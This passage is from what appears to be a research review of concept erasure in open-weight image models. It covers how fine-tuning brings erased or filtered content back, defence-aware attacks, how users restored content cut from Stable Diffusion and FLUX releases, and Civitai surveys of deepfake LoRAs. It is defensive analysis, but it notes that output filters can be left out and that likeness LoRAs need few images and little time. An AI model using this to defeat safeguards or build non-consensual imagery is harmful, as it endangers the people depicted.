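$$L_{\text{erase}}(\theta) + \alpha\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta) + \beta\,[\,L_{\text{erase}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - L_{\text{erase}}(\theta)\,]$$

$L_{\text{erase}}$ is low when the concept is absent, $L_{\text{keep}}$ is low when other predictions match the original model's, and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ is what $\theta$ becomes after fine-tuning. To minimise the bracket, the developer has to know how $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ would move if $\theta$ moved. For $T$ steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the exact answer is a product of matrices, one for each step:

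$$\frac{\partial \theta_{\text{FT}}}{\partial \theta} = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}(I - \eta H_t)$$

where $H_t$ is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss at step $t$. A program would have to store the model at every step and work back through them all, which takes too much memory for a large image model.

ResAlign describes only where the path ends. Fine-tuning usually leaves a model close to its starting point, so Li, Gu and colleagues treat the result as a compromise between fitting the user's pictures and staying nearby:

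$$\theta_{\text{FT}} \approx \arg\min_{\theta'}\; L_{\text{FT}}(\theta') + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\|\theta' - \theta\|^2$$

Here $L_{\text{FT}}$ is the user's training loss, and a larger $\gamma$ lets the model move further. At the minimum the slope is zero. Differentiating that condition gives an equation for $x$, the gradient the developer needs:

$$(I + \gamma H)\,x = \nabla L_{\text{erase}}(\theta_{\text{FT}})$$

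The equation uses the curvature $H$ only at the end point. The program solves it by starting from $x = 0$ and repeatedly replacing $x$ with $\nabla L_{\text{erase}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - \gamma Hx$, which avoids writing out the full matrix $H$. In a model with one weight, a gradient of 1, a curvature of 0.5 and $\gamma = 1$, the exact answer is 2/3, or about 0.667. Five repetitions, the number ResAlign uses, give 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875.

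The value of $\gamma$ is a poor match for the training it represents. When training is short, the compromise matches plain gradient descent only if $\gamma$ is close to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. ResAlign's rehearsals use at most 30 steps and a learning rate of at most 0.0001, so this product is at most 0.003, but $\gamma$ is 1. In the one-weight example, the true factor would be about 0.9985, not 0.667. This comparison doesn't apply directly to Adam, which the rehearsals also use, because Adam rescales every step.

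ResAlign's gradient formula may not matter much, because most of the benefit came from rehearsing with varied data. When Li, Gu and colleagues added the method's components one at a time, the gradient calculation alone lowered the rate of unsafe content after harmless fine-tuning from 22.7% to 18.3%. Varying the pictures used in the rehearsals then lowered it to 3.2%, and also varying the training method, learning rate, number of steps and optimiser lowered it to 1.9%.

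Li, Gu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why the erasure should last. If fine-tuning moves $d$ weights by a small random amount of size $\sigma$, the average rise in the erasure loss is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2d}\,\text{Tr}\big(\nabla^2 L_{\text{erase}}(\theta)\big)$$

so a flatter loss makes the erasure more stable. This assumes that the movement has no preferred direction. Relearning has an obvious one, and even harmless fine-tuning can lean towards a related concept, so the argument explains stability under random disturbance better than resistance to a determined user.

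### The same harmless training for eight methods

Most tests use different data, training lengths and measures. Li, Gu and colleagues provide the widest direct comparison. They took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which different methods had erased a category of unsafe content, then fine-tuned each for 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. One training set came from DreamBench++, a collection for testing personalisation, and the other from DiffusionDB, a collection of pictures that users had made with Stable Diffusion. The table gives the percentage of generated pictures that contained the erased content, which was 36.0% for the original model.

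| | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8 | 10.4 | 29.8 |
| Receler | 6.3 | 14.2 | 18.3 |
| RECE | 4.3 | 7.4 | 11.6 |
| LCFDSD-NG | 7.9 | 22.4 | 24.7 |
| IMMA | not given | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| Meta-Unlearning | not given | 11.3 | 15.2 |
| ResAlign | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.9 |

ResAlign did best by a wide margin on both sets. RECE, which has no special defence against fine-tuning, did at least as well as IMMA and Meta-Unlearning, which were designed to survive it. RECE had also come first in SPQR's main test of harmless fine-tuning.

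*Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, by Pan, Gao and colleagues, presents LCFDSD-NG, a defence designed to keep the model's internal representations of safe and unsafe pictures far apart. Li, Gu and colleagues applied it to an ESD model, but the model ended up producing more unsafe content than with ESD alone.

AdvUnlearn, which edits the text encoder, had largely withstood a LoRA that did not change that encoder. In this comparison, fine-tuning also updated the text encoder, and AdvUnlearn lost most of its effect after training on DiffusionDB.

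The group that designed ResAlign ran all of these tests. ResAlign's rehearsals drew partly on DiffusionDB, though not on the pictures in the test set. This may have helped it on the second test, but can't explain its even better result on DreamBench++. ResAlign also kept the rate low over 500 steps of fine-tuning. Under LoRA training with learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.001, the rate stayed between 0.1% and 6.9%. On SDXL, LoRA training raised it from 3.3% to at most 5.9%.

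Li, Gu and colleagues say that ResAlign beats IMMA and Meta-Unlearning partly because those methods ignore how the simulated training depends on the starting weights. This is doubtful for Meta-Unlearning, since Gao, Pang and colleagues describe backpropagating through that training. A better explanation is that ResAlign simulates more varied training, which is also consistent with its own ablation study.

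### Training a substitute

DiMUM, the method of Yuan and colleagues, doesn't simulate fine-tuning. It trains the model to draw something else when a prompt names the erased concept. The developer builds a set $D_{\text{sub}}$ that pairs the erased prompt with pictures of other things, and minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{keep}}}\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t\,|\,c)\|^2 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{sub}}}\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t\,|\,c)\|^2$$

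where $D_{\text{keep}}$ holds ordinary pictures with their correct captions. Both terms are the usual training loss, so the model can settle into the new association as it would into any other.

Yuan and colleagues tested DiMUM with their relearning attack, which trains the model on everything except the erased concept. In the small CIFAR-10 model, they ran erasure for 20,000 steps, then the attack for up to 60,000 steps on new photographs. Cats appeared in at most 20.4% of pictures with DiMUM and 69.1% with SalUn. For automobiles, the peaks were 0.7% with DiMUM and 13.5% with SalUn. In the larger model of painting styles, they ran the attack for 10,000 steps. Van Gogh's style peaked at 17% after 1,000 steps of DiMUM and at 2% after 2,000 steps.

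DiMUM looks promising against resurgence in these long tests, but none of the training pictures showed the erased concept, so it is untested against ordinary relearning. DiMUM teaches the prompt a new meaning, and nothing in it prevents a user from teaching the old one again. A user who has Van Gogh's paintings can caption them "Van Gogh" and minimise the same loss that DiMUM uses.

### Erasing in directions that other pictures don't use

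Projected gradient unlearning strengthens an existing erasure with 100 further training steps. The method runs the model on prompts for reference objects that look like the erased one and records the inputs $r$ to each layer. From these it finds the directions that account for a chosen share of the activity, and a projection $P$ onto them. The weight gradient at a layer has the form $g\,r^{\top}$, where $g$ is the error signal, and the developer removes the part that lies in the reference directions:

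$$\Delta W = -\eta\,g\,r^{\top}(I - P)$$

The update then has no effect on any input that lies entirely within those directions.

Aladawi and colleagues write that later fine-tuning "cannot undo the achieved erasure". The mathematics doesn't support this, because the projection constrains only the developer's 100 extra steps. Once the weights are public, a user's gradients can point in any direction. The paper could defend the weaker claim that training won't affect the part of the weights those steps changed if it uses pictures whose layer inputs stay within the reference directions, such as pictures of other small white balls. But nothing keeps the layer inputs for pictures of golf balls within those directions.

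Aladawi and colleagues' results fit the weaker claim. In their ten-stage test with harmless pictures, the extra steps cut the ESD-u model's peak detection rate for Van Gogh's style from 71.4% to 28.6%. They call this complete protection because it is below their 30% threshold, although the style still appeared in more than a quarter of the pictures. The peak rate for golf balls fell from 75% to 40%. When golf balls were erased with ESD-x, the extra steps didn't delay their return. A UCE erasure that had failed from the start had a detection rate of 95% with or without the extra steps.

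The results also depended on how many directions the developer protected. For Van Gogh, two intermediate settings kept the rate below the threshold, while a lower and a higher one let the style return at the eighth stage. The comparison doesn't include an ESD-u model given 100 more steps without the projection, so some of the gain may come from the extra erasure rather than the projection.

Aladawi and colleagues ran Meta-Unlearning through the same stages, providing a useful independent test of the method. Golf balls peaked at 22.5%, lower than with projection, but Van Gogh's style reached 35.2%. They suggest that projection suits styles and Meta-Unlearning suits objects, but this is only a guess based on one style and one object.

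In *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted 300 individual training images from a model one after another and found that later deletions could bring back images deleted earlier. With EraseDiff, 53.9% of the images that the model had at first forgotten had returned by the end. Their own method, LASTING, searches around each image for a similar one that the model can still denoise easily, and erases that. It reduced the figure to 3.1%, compared with 7.9% for the method it builds on. The later training consisted of the developer's own deletions, so the result is weak evidence about fine-tuning by users, but it is a reason to check an erasure more than once.

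### A safety LoRA that comes off during training

*Safety Alignment Backfires* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) begins with an effect in FLUX.1, a released model that the researchers had not edited. FLUX.1 rarely draws an artist's signature, even when the prompt asks for one. After 2,000 steps of LoRA training on Pokémon pictures without signatures, the share of its images with a signature rose from 3% to 25%.

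They found a similar resurgence in erased models. When they trained an ESD model on cartoon pictures, the erased content returned before the model had picked up the cartoon style. Subtracting the user's LoRA from the weights, instead of adding it, made the erased content rarer. The LoRA had apparently learned both the new style and how to cancel the erasure.

Their remedy keeps the erasure in a LoRA of its own, $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$. The user's LoRA trains on the original weights while the safety LoRA is detached, and the developer adds both for generation:

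$$W = W_{\text{original}} + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W_{\text{user}}$$

With no erasure present during training, the user's LoRA has nothing to cancel.

For Van Gogh's style, Kim, Choi and colleagues measured the CLIP similarity of generated images to prompts that named his paintings. The original model scored 0.313 and the erased one 0.171. After LoRA training on three sets of cartoon pictures, the average was 0.199 if the safety LoRA stayed on during training and 0.165 if it was detached and then reattached afterwards. Detaching it helped more with one kind of unsafe content, whose rate rose from 4.5% to an average of 17.1% with the safety LoRA left on, but only to 6.1% with it detached during training.

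This arrangement suits a company that fine-tunes models on its own servers. The customer sends pictures, and the company trains on the original weights and puts the safety LoRA back before the customer generates anything. It fails with open weights because users must have the original model to follow the procedure. Anyone who doesn't put the safety LoRA back has an unerased model with a new LoRA.

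A developer could instead merge the safety LoRA into the model permanently and publish only the merged weights. Users then can't detach it, but the erasure is again fragile under further training. In one of the paper's tests, the share of unsafe pictures rose from 3.9% to 20.0% when both the erasure and the later training used LoRAs. When ESD had edited the full weights, a user's LoRA left the rate almost unchanged, at 8.9% compared with 9.2%. A detachable erasure may therefore be a poor choice if users will train the model with it attached. Kim, Choi and colleagues describe the method as an intermediate solution.

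### What resistance costs other users

A developer wants a model that learns quickly from almost any pictures but slowly from pictures of the erased concept. These aims conflict when a picture shows both the erased concept and permitted content. Meta-Unlearning builds this conflict into its design by deliberately tying the erased concept to related harmless ones. If the erased concept were golf balls, a sports photographer who fine-tuned the model on tournament photos might trigger damage meant to stop people from relearning the concept.

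Gao, Pang and colleagues show sample pictures from models trained for 100 steps on subjects such as dogs and houses, and the picture quality held up. These subjects are very different from the erased content, and sample pictures don't measure how well a model learns something new.

The evidence for ResAlign is better. Li, Gu and colleagues personalised both ResAlign and the original model with four methods, including DreamBooth and LoRA, and compared the results with the users' pictures. On CLIP image similarity, a DreamBooth dog scored 0.947 with ResAlign and 0.953 with the original, and a Pokémon LoRA scored 0.651 and 0.654. An artistic style scored slightly higher with ResAlign. Faces showed the largest loss, from 0.611 with the original to 0.583 with ResAlign. Pictures of people are close to the content that ResAlign had erased, so this loss may be an early sign of the conflict between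 preventing relearning and allowing harmless personalisation.

Most of these methods reduce ordinary image quality only slightly. For pictures of everyday scenes, ResAlign's FID was 18.2, against 16.9 for the original model. Adding Meta-Unlearning to an existing erasure raised FID by at most 1.6 points, from 17.6 to 19.2 with UCE, and improved some scores. Pan, Gao and colleagues' defence reduced quality far more, with FIDs of 31.7 and 47.2 for its two versions. DiMUM's FID on painting styles rose from 40.9 to 48.1 when the developer extended the erasure from 2,000 to 5,000 steps. Kim, Choi and colleagues' detachable LoRA caused no measurable loss of quality in DreamBooth training.

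Models treated with the standard form of ResAlign can produce distorted, mosaic-like pictures when prompted for the erased content or something close to it, a side effect that FID on everyday scenes does not measure. Replacing ResAlign's erasure loss with ESD's, which is meant to give more sensible pictures, raised the rate of unsafe content from 0.1% to 6.1% before fine-tuning and to between 8.2% and 11.8% afterwards.

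The time a developer needs to apply these methods varies widely. Li, Gu and colleagues timed ESD at 14 minutes, ResAlign at 58 minutes and Meta-Unlearning at about 12 hours. Aladawi and colleagues report roughly 2 hours for Meta-Unlearning and 6 minutes for projection. Even 12 hours is short compared with the time it takes to train the original model, so speed is unlikely to decide which method a developer uses.

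### Training chosen to defeat the defence

A defence trained against certain kinds of fine-tuning may fail against others, and a user who has read the paper describing the defence knows which kinds it was trained against. *One Step to the Side* (2026) surveys 15 recent defences of foundation models against malicious fine-tuning and reports that most evaluations used fixed attacks that took no account of the defence.

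Li, Gu and colleagues tried two attacks aimed at ResAlign. One rewarded fine-tuning for moving the weights far from their starting point, in case the protection held only near it. The other began with harmless pictures and gradually introduced unsafe ones. Neither did much better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data. However, ResAlign's own designers devised both attacks, and rewarding distance alone is a crude approach, since most directions away from the erased weights don't lead back to the concept.

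Ordinary fine-tuning on unwanted pictures was already fairly effective. When all the training pictures were unsafe, ResAlign's rate reached about 24% under the first attack, two-thirds of the original model's 36.0%. Li, Gu and colleagues say this was close to the result without the attack. When only some of the training pictures were unsafe, ResAlign's rate stayed well below those of the other methods, most of which approached the original model's rate once a fifth of the pictures were unsafe. This matters for users who accidentally include a few unsafe pictures in their collections.

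The independent tests of IMMA and Meta-Unlearning used harmless pictures for fine-tuning, so they measured only resurgence. Only the methods' own designers tested deliberate relearning. Li, Gu and colleagues doubt that any defence can fully prevent relearning, since a user can always teach the model the erased concept as if it were new. A method that blocked this completely would probably also have to block many of the intended uses of DreamBooth and LoRA.

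## How users restored content removed from Stable Diffusion and Flux releases

Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, the companies behind Stable Diffusion and FLUX, have both released open models with content removed, though neither says it used a method such as ESD or UCE. Company statements and press reports from the time explain the removals in some detail, but give almost no dates, data sizes or computing costs for the versions that users restored. The best-documented restoration was carried out by Stability AI itself.

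### Filtered data, suppression and output filters

Developers can keep content out of an open model in three ways, and users have to undo each one differently. A developer can filter pictures out of the training data before the first training run, in which case the user has to supply the missing material. A developer can also suppress content by training the finished model further until it stops drawing it. Concept erasure is a form of suppression, and in experiments with ESD and similar methods, more training often reversed it. The third way is an output filter, which only checks the finished pictures, so a user can leave it out.

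The word "filter" causes confusion because people use it for both cleaning training data and checking output. *HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies data filtering in two ways. Its introduction lists it with methods that change the model's own behaviour, but its review of earlier work groups it with prompt filters and output checkers as "surface-level patches". The introduction's classification fits Stable Diffusion 2.0 better, because the choice of data affected all the training that followed and users have no separate component to switch off.

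### The data filter in Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Its announcement, *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, described two changes whose effects users later found hard to tell apart. The company had removed adult content from the training data and replaced OpenAI's text encoder with OpenCLIP, a new encoder from LAION, the organisation that had also assembled the training images.

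LAION's classifier scores each picture from 0 to 1 for the estimated probability that it is unsafe. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the cut-off as 0.1 and calls it conservative. The company therefore discarded pictures that the classifier rated as probably harmless. If 1,000 portraits each scored 0.2 and the scores were accurate, about 800 would be harmless, but the cut-off would remove all 1,000.

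Strict filtering still didn't remove the content completely. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a thread on the forum of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, one participant reported that version 2.0 still easily produced explicit pictures and that a widely used software library didn't include an output checker for the model by default. This was one user's informal test, but it is a reason not to assume that version 2.0 was trained without any explicit images.

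### Complaints about people, artists and celebrities

Users missed more than sexual content. Fortune (2022) reported that the new version also made it harder to generate celebrities, and PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022) described complaints that it could no longer imitate particular artists. Users quoted by Creative Bloq accused Stability AI of weakening the model and deciding for them what they could draw.

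Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, defended the data filter as protection against child abuse. He argued that an open model shouldn't contain both children and sexual content, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Black Forest Labs later gave a similar reason for filtering its own data, saying that a model can combine lawful elements into an unlawful picture.

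Users had noticed that adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a painter of fantasy scenes, no longer produced Rutkowski's style. Mostaque denied that the company had removed artists on purpose and blamed the new text encoder. Mostaque said OpenAI had trained the old encoder on data with many artists and celebrities, whereas LAION's data had few, so users who wanted them would have to fine-tune them back in.

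The encoder probably explains only some of the loss. Stability AI described version 2.1 as much better at art styles, though it used the same encoder, so the improvement must have had another cause. One user in Creative Bloq's report complained that LAION's classifier flagged every other classical painting. If that was roughly true, a filter meant for sexual content also removed a lot of art. Later evidence suggests that the newer models had learned many famous faces. Suriyakumar and colleagues used ESD to erase celebrities from version 2.1, but the celebrities returned after training on portraits of other people, so the model must already have learned their faces.

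A painter's style that disappears because the encoder doesn't recognise the name should be fairly easy to restore, since the unfamiliar name can serve as the rare string of characters that DreamBooth links to new images. A hobbyist can restore one style this way, but the training has to be repeated for every missing painter, and restoring everything that version 1.5 could draw is a much larger project.

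### How Stability AI loosened its own filter

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 7 December 2022, about two weeks after version 2.0. *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains that the filter used for version 2.0 had sharply reduced the number of people in the training data. Version 2.0 was good at buildings and landscapes, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. For 2.1, the company fine-tuned version 2.0 on data chosen with a looser filter.

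Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* gives the new cut-off as 0.98, so the filter removed only pictures that the classifier scored as almost certainly unsafe. Stability AI says the filter still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes. That is hard to accept in full, because if the scores are accurate, the new filter kept pictures scoring 0.5, half of which are unsafe, and pictures scoring 0.9, nine in ten of which are unsafe. The classifier may have scored harmless pictures too high, in which case the company's description would be closer to the truth.

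The two model cards allow a rough estimate of the compute used for version 2.1's extra training. The base version of 2.0 trained for 550,000 steps on small images and 850,000 on images with four times as many pixels. Version 2.1 added 220,000 steps, or 16% of the original total. If compute per step rises in proportion to the number of pixels, the extra training used about 22% as much compute as the original. At the batch size listed for version 2.0, the model would have processed about 450 million images during the extra training, counting repeats.

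Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues put the total computing for version 2.0 at 150,000 GPU-hours, while Stability AI's model card gives 200,000, under a heading that still refers to version 1. The extra training took perhaps 20,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, depending on which figure is right and how much of it went into other variants of the model. That is three to seven days on the 256 data-centre GPUs that Stability AI used for version 2.0, which fits the two-week gap between the releases.

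Stability AI used far more data and computing than restoring a single subject would have required, because it wanted to improve people, hands, popular culture and art styles in a general-purpose model. It already had the images and hardware. The company reports that anatomy and artistic styles improved, but it gives no detection rates, so how much of the removed content returned is unknown.

### What users did about version 2.0

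Mostaque encouraged users to restore the content they missed. According to The Decoder, he compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base, to which the community could add toppings with DreamBooth. He also said that removing content from a trained model is hard and adding it is much easier, and presented this approach as the plan for later releases. Filtering the data thus made the developer's own model safer by default, but was never meant to keep a determined user from putting the content back.

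According to The Decoder, one community group planned to break away from the official models and crowdfund unrestricted ones. This suggests that broad restoration cost more than most hobbyists could pay, but the report doesn't mention a finished model or a budget.

Many users also had the easier option of staying with version 1.5, which was still free to download, had the old text encoder, and worked with the prompts and add-on files people already had. Nobody knows how many did, because use on home computers isn't tracked, and counts of downloads or adapters measure activity on a website rather than the number of people using the model. Version 1.5 did remain in use, since Horwitz and colleagues collected LoRA fine-tunes of it from a model-sharing site for their 2024 study.

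The history of Stable Diffusion 2.0 is hard to interpret because version 1.5 remained available. If few people restored the content removed from 2.0, it may be because 1.5 already did what they wanted.

### Stable Diffusion 3

Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024, having again screened the training data for explicit content. Users soon shared pictures of badly deformed people, and many blamed the screening. This was plausible because the filter used for version 2.0 had removed many harmless pictures of people. But version 3 also had a new architecture and new text encoders, and no public experiment separated the effects of these changes from those of the data screening.

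The licence also discouraged people. A large model-sharing site stopped hosting the model because of the licence terms, which Stability AI revised in July. Anyone who wanted to restore the missing content had to start with a model that was bad at drawing people and had an uncertain legal status. There is no reliable figure for the resources a restoration required.

Even a clear difference between two releases may not result from deliberate removal. On prompts that favoured the older model, Li and colleagues' classifier detected Van Gogh's style less often in pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 than from version 1.4, but Stability AI had not announced that it was erasing Van Gogh. New training data, captions or encoders can weaken a style by accident, in which case a user who trains it back in is repairing a side effect rather than reversing a deliberate removal.

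### What Black Forest Labs filtered and suppressed

Black Forest Labs, whose founders include several of Stable Diffusion's creators, released the first FLUX models in August 2024. Its safety measures have changed since then. The company joined the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that helps firms detect known images of child abuse, in March 2025, according to the foundation's *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content* (2025), so the charity's tools came too late for the original FLUX.1 training data. The model card that NVIDIA hosts for FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], an image-editing model released later in 2025, describes both filtering before training and targeted suppression afterwards.

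Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* describes the steps taken to limit harmful output from FLUX.2, whose first open model appeared in November 2025. The company filtered several categories of sexual content and known child abuse images out of the training data. After the main training run, it fine-tuned the model several times to suppress certain concepts and behaviours, both for text prompts and for edits to uploaded pictures. Outside testers then looked for prompts that got past these measures, and the company used their findings to train the model further. A final outside test came before the decision to release. *FLUX.2 dev* describes the same filtering and later fine-tuning for the largest model in the family.

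These cards cover sexual and abusive content but don't mention suppressing artists' styles or ordinary objects, so FLUX.2 has no direct equivalent of the Rutkowski or golf ball cases.

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports a test in which Cinder, a testing company, tried nearly 4,000 prompts and people judged the images. Suppression cut failures by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. The five FLUX.2 models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open models. The published chart shows each rate relative to the worst model in the comparison, so the actual failure rates aren't public.

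The earlier versions had already been trained on filtered data, yet they failed about four to fifty times as often as the finished ones. Filtering alone therefore left many failures, which may partly reflect pictures that the filter missed. These failures may also be unavoidable in a model that can edit photographs, because the user's own picture supplies much of what the filter kept out of the training data. In either case, much of FLUX.2's resistance to unwanted prompts appears to come from later fine-tuning, which is the kind of measure that relearning experiments most often reverse.

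Black Forest Labs acknowledges that Cinder's tests couldn't measure resistance to fine-tuning or LoRAs, but expects its safeguards to raise the "expertise, data, and compute barrier" for anyone trying to remove them. The company may be right, but the experiments on ESD and other published methods can't settle the question because it hasn't explained how its own suppression works. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found no list of data sources and no training code for FLUX.2 [dev], so outsiders can't check the filtering either.

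The same model card describes the 4-billion-weight model as ideal for fine-tuning and LoRA training. Most people who train it will have harmless aims, but harmless training can also weaken a safeguard. The artists' signatures that returned to FLUX.1 during Kim, Choi and colleagues' LoRA training may be an example, but it is unknown whether Black Forest Labs had deliberately suppressed them.

### Output filters and licences

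Black Forest Labs also supplies filters that check prompts, uploaded images and generated images. Its licence requires users of the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 models to run these filters or review images by hand. The company only encourages filtering for the smaller models, which are released under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence.

The company says that ordinary moderation of this kind could remove nearly all the remaining failures. That is plausible for a business that runs FLUX.2 as a service and wants to keep its licence, but not for a private user who ignores the terms. If someone reports getting unwanted content from an open model on the day of its release, a missing output filter may therefore be the reason, and the report is not evidence that anyone retrained the weights.

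### Open releases in 2026

Black Forest Labs has continued to filter its training data. Its *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure required by EU law, describes the pictures, video and audio used for FLUX 3 as safety-filtered. The disclosure contains no claim about suppression, but the form covers only training data. The company also trained FLUX 3 partly on pictures made by its earlier models. If those models were suppressed, their pictures would have contained little of the suppressed content, so some of the effect of the earlier suppression may have passed into the new data.

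Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced an open model in that family on 15 October. The announcement makes no claim of suppression either. It focuses on quality, speed and customisation, and says that common tools supported LoRA training from the first day. A launch announcement is a poor source on safety measures, so the omission is weak evidence that the company has dropped them.

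Nvidia published the weights of its first text-to-image model in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* that the licence allows only non-commercial research and that the model builds pictures piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. Most of what researchers know about relearning comes from diffusion models, so it may not predict how quickly a removed concept would return in a model like this.

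### Whether filtered training cost more to undo

Restoring an erased concept seems to take far less compute than making up for a strict filter, judging by the best figures for each. Stability AI spent tens of thousands of GPU-hours making up for its strict filter. *Concept Score Relearning* restored a concept erased from FLUX.1-dev in five minutes on a single GPU, using less than 1/200,000 as much GPU time.

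That ratio is unreliable because Stability AI was improving a whole model for the public, while the FLUX experiment restored one concept at a time and measured only whether it appeared. The researchers had also erased the concepts themselves and used the original model as a teacher. Nobody outside Black Forest Labs can do the same with FLUX.2, because the company hasn't released the versions from before suppression.

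The companies expected the opposite. Mostaque, whose company had filtered its training data, told users they could easily add the content back, while Black Forest Labs, which had added suppression, expects restoration to be difficult. Both had reasons to say so, since Mostaque was answering accusations of censorship and Black Forest Labs was defending an open release. Neither backed the prediction with a relearning test.

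The releases also combined the measures in ways that make them hard to separate.

| | Data filtered before training | Suppression afterwards | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Adult content, cut-off 0.1 | None described | Off by default in a common library |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Adult content, cut-off 0.98 | None described | Not stated |
| FLUX.2 [dev] and 9-billion-weight models | Sexual content and known abuse images | Several rounds | Licence requires it or manual review |
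| FLUX.2 4-billion-weight models | Sexual content and known abuse images | Several rounds | Encouraged |

None of these models relied on suppression alone. Comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with FLUX.2 therefore means comparing filtering alone with filtering plus suppression, in models that have different designs and were released three years apart. The two Stable Diffusion releases are much more alike, but they differ in how strict the filter was and how long they were trained.

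A shortage of restored versions of FLUX.2 [dev] could simply mean that few hobbyists have the hardware to train it. Its 32 billion weights take up 64 GB at ordinary 16-bit precision, more than a consumer graphics card can hold, while the 5.6 billion weights of FLUX 3 Image Klein take up 11.2 GB. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model or to produce pictures in fewer steps, can also make further training harder, regardless of what the developer has suppressed. This is partly why Black Forest Labs recommends its undistilled models for fine-tuning.

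Community interest in retraining a model depends on its image quality, its licence and the alternatives. People put months of work into a model they like and whose images they are allowed to sell, but they have little reason to repair one that draws people badly. They may also have less reason to retrain FLUX.2 because they could switch to a model that already produces the unwanted content. In Black Forest Labs' tests, rival open models produced it more than ten times as often as FLUX.2.

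A proper comparison of filtering and suppression needs two versions of one model, one trained on filtered data and the other trained normally, with the content suppressed afterward. Researchers would then try to restore the content in each, using the same images and the same amount of compute. O'Brien and colleagues ran a test of this kind on language models and found that the filtered models resisted restoration for much longer. No company has run one on a released image model.

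The histories are also incomplete, which could bias them in either direction. Users rarely publish poor results, so the published versions make restoration look easier than it is. Successful restorations disappear too. Black Forest Labs asks websites to take down misused versions of its models, and notes that Hugging Face and Civitai, two large sharing sites, moderate LoRAs made to generate intimate pictures of real people without their consent. This shows that people make such LoRAs, but not how long they took to train or how well they worked.

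## What surveys of model-sharing sites show about LoRAs and merged checkpoints

Civitai and Hugging Face keep public catalogues of user-uploaded LoRAs and checkpoints, and several research groups have counted what these and similar hubs contain. The counts show what users want image models to draw and how quickly files that let models draw it can spread. They are much weaker evidence about erasure, because people made most of these files for models that had no concepts erased.

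### Models of real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected all 34,439 Civitai models that their creators had tagged "Celebrity". Four-fifths were LoRAs, and the models had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. An initial check suggested that the tag almost always meant a photorealistic imitation of an identifiable person. Not all of the people imitated were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

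A small group of users uploaded many of the models. Of the 2,804 uploaders, about half had uploaded just one model, and a single user had uploaded 975.

Hawkins and colleagues then labelled a second sample by hand, using names and descriptions. It contained 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names, excluding those with few downloads. Identifiable people were the subject of 7% of the Stable Diffusion models and 29% of the Flux models, and 96% of those people were women. These shares apply only to fairly popular models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names, not to everything on the two sites.

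The paper's best-known figures are that such a model needs as few as 20 images and about 15 minutes of training on a consumer computer. Hawkins and colleagues took these figures from creators' descriptions, guidance on Civitai and online tutorials, and didn't train a model themselves. Some of the most popular models used about 200 images. The 15-minute figure is still believable, because DreamBooth training can be even faster.

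### How much of Civitai is explicit or abusive

Two surveys tried to cover all of Civitai. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*, collected the public records of all 87,042 models and 2.7 million images on the site up to December 2023. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, did the same in January 2025, when the site had 231,252 models and 40.6 million images.

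Wei and colleagues estimate that 23.5% of models imitate real people, while Wagner and Cetinic estimate 15.3% (33,804 adapters). Wei and colleagues used ChatGPT to sort the 500 most common tags into themes, corrected the result by hand, and counted any model with a tag in the deepfake group. That group included "realism", so they could have counted LoRAs that make pictures more realistic without imitating a real person. Wagner and Cetinic relied on Civitai's own marker for a "person of interest", which is narrower but misses any model without it. Their estimate is probably the better one.

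Explicit content is much more common among the images than among the models. In Wei and colleagues' data, 17% of models but 72% of images had tags for "not safe for work" content, which includes nudity and sexual material. Wagner and Cetinic report that the share of such images rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. However, they appear to count everything above Civitai's mildest rating, and the next rating up includes revealing clothes.

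Requests are a more direct sign of demand. Civitai let users offer payment for a model or picture they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 of these offers from October 2023 to January 2025, of which 2,984 (62%) were for LoRAs. Of all the offers, 48% sought or allowed explicit content, under a stricter definition that doesn't count revealing clothes as explicit, and 323 asked for depictions of a real person.

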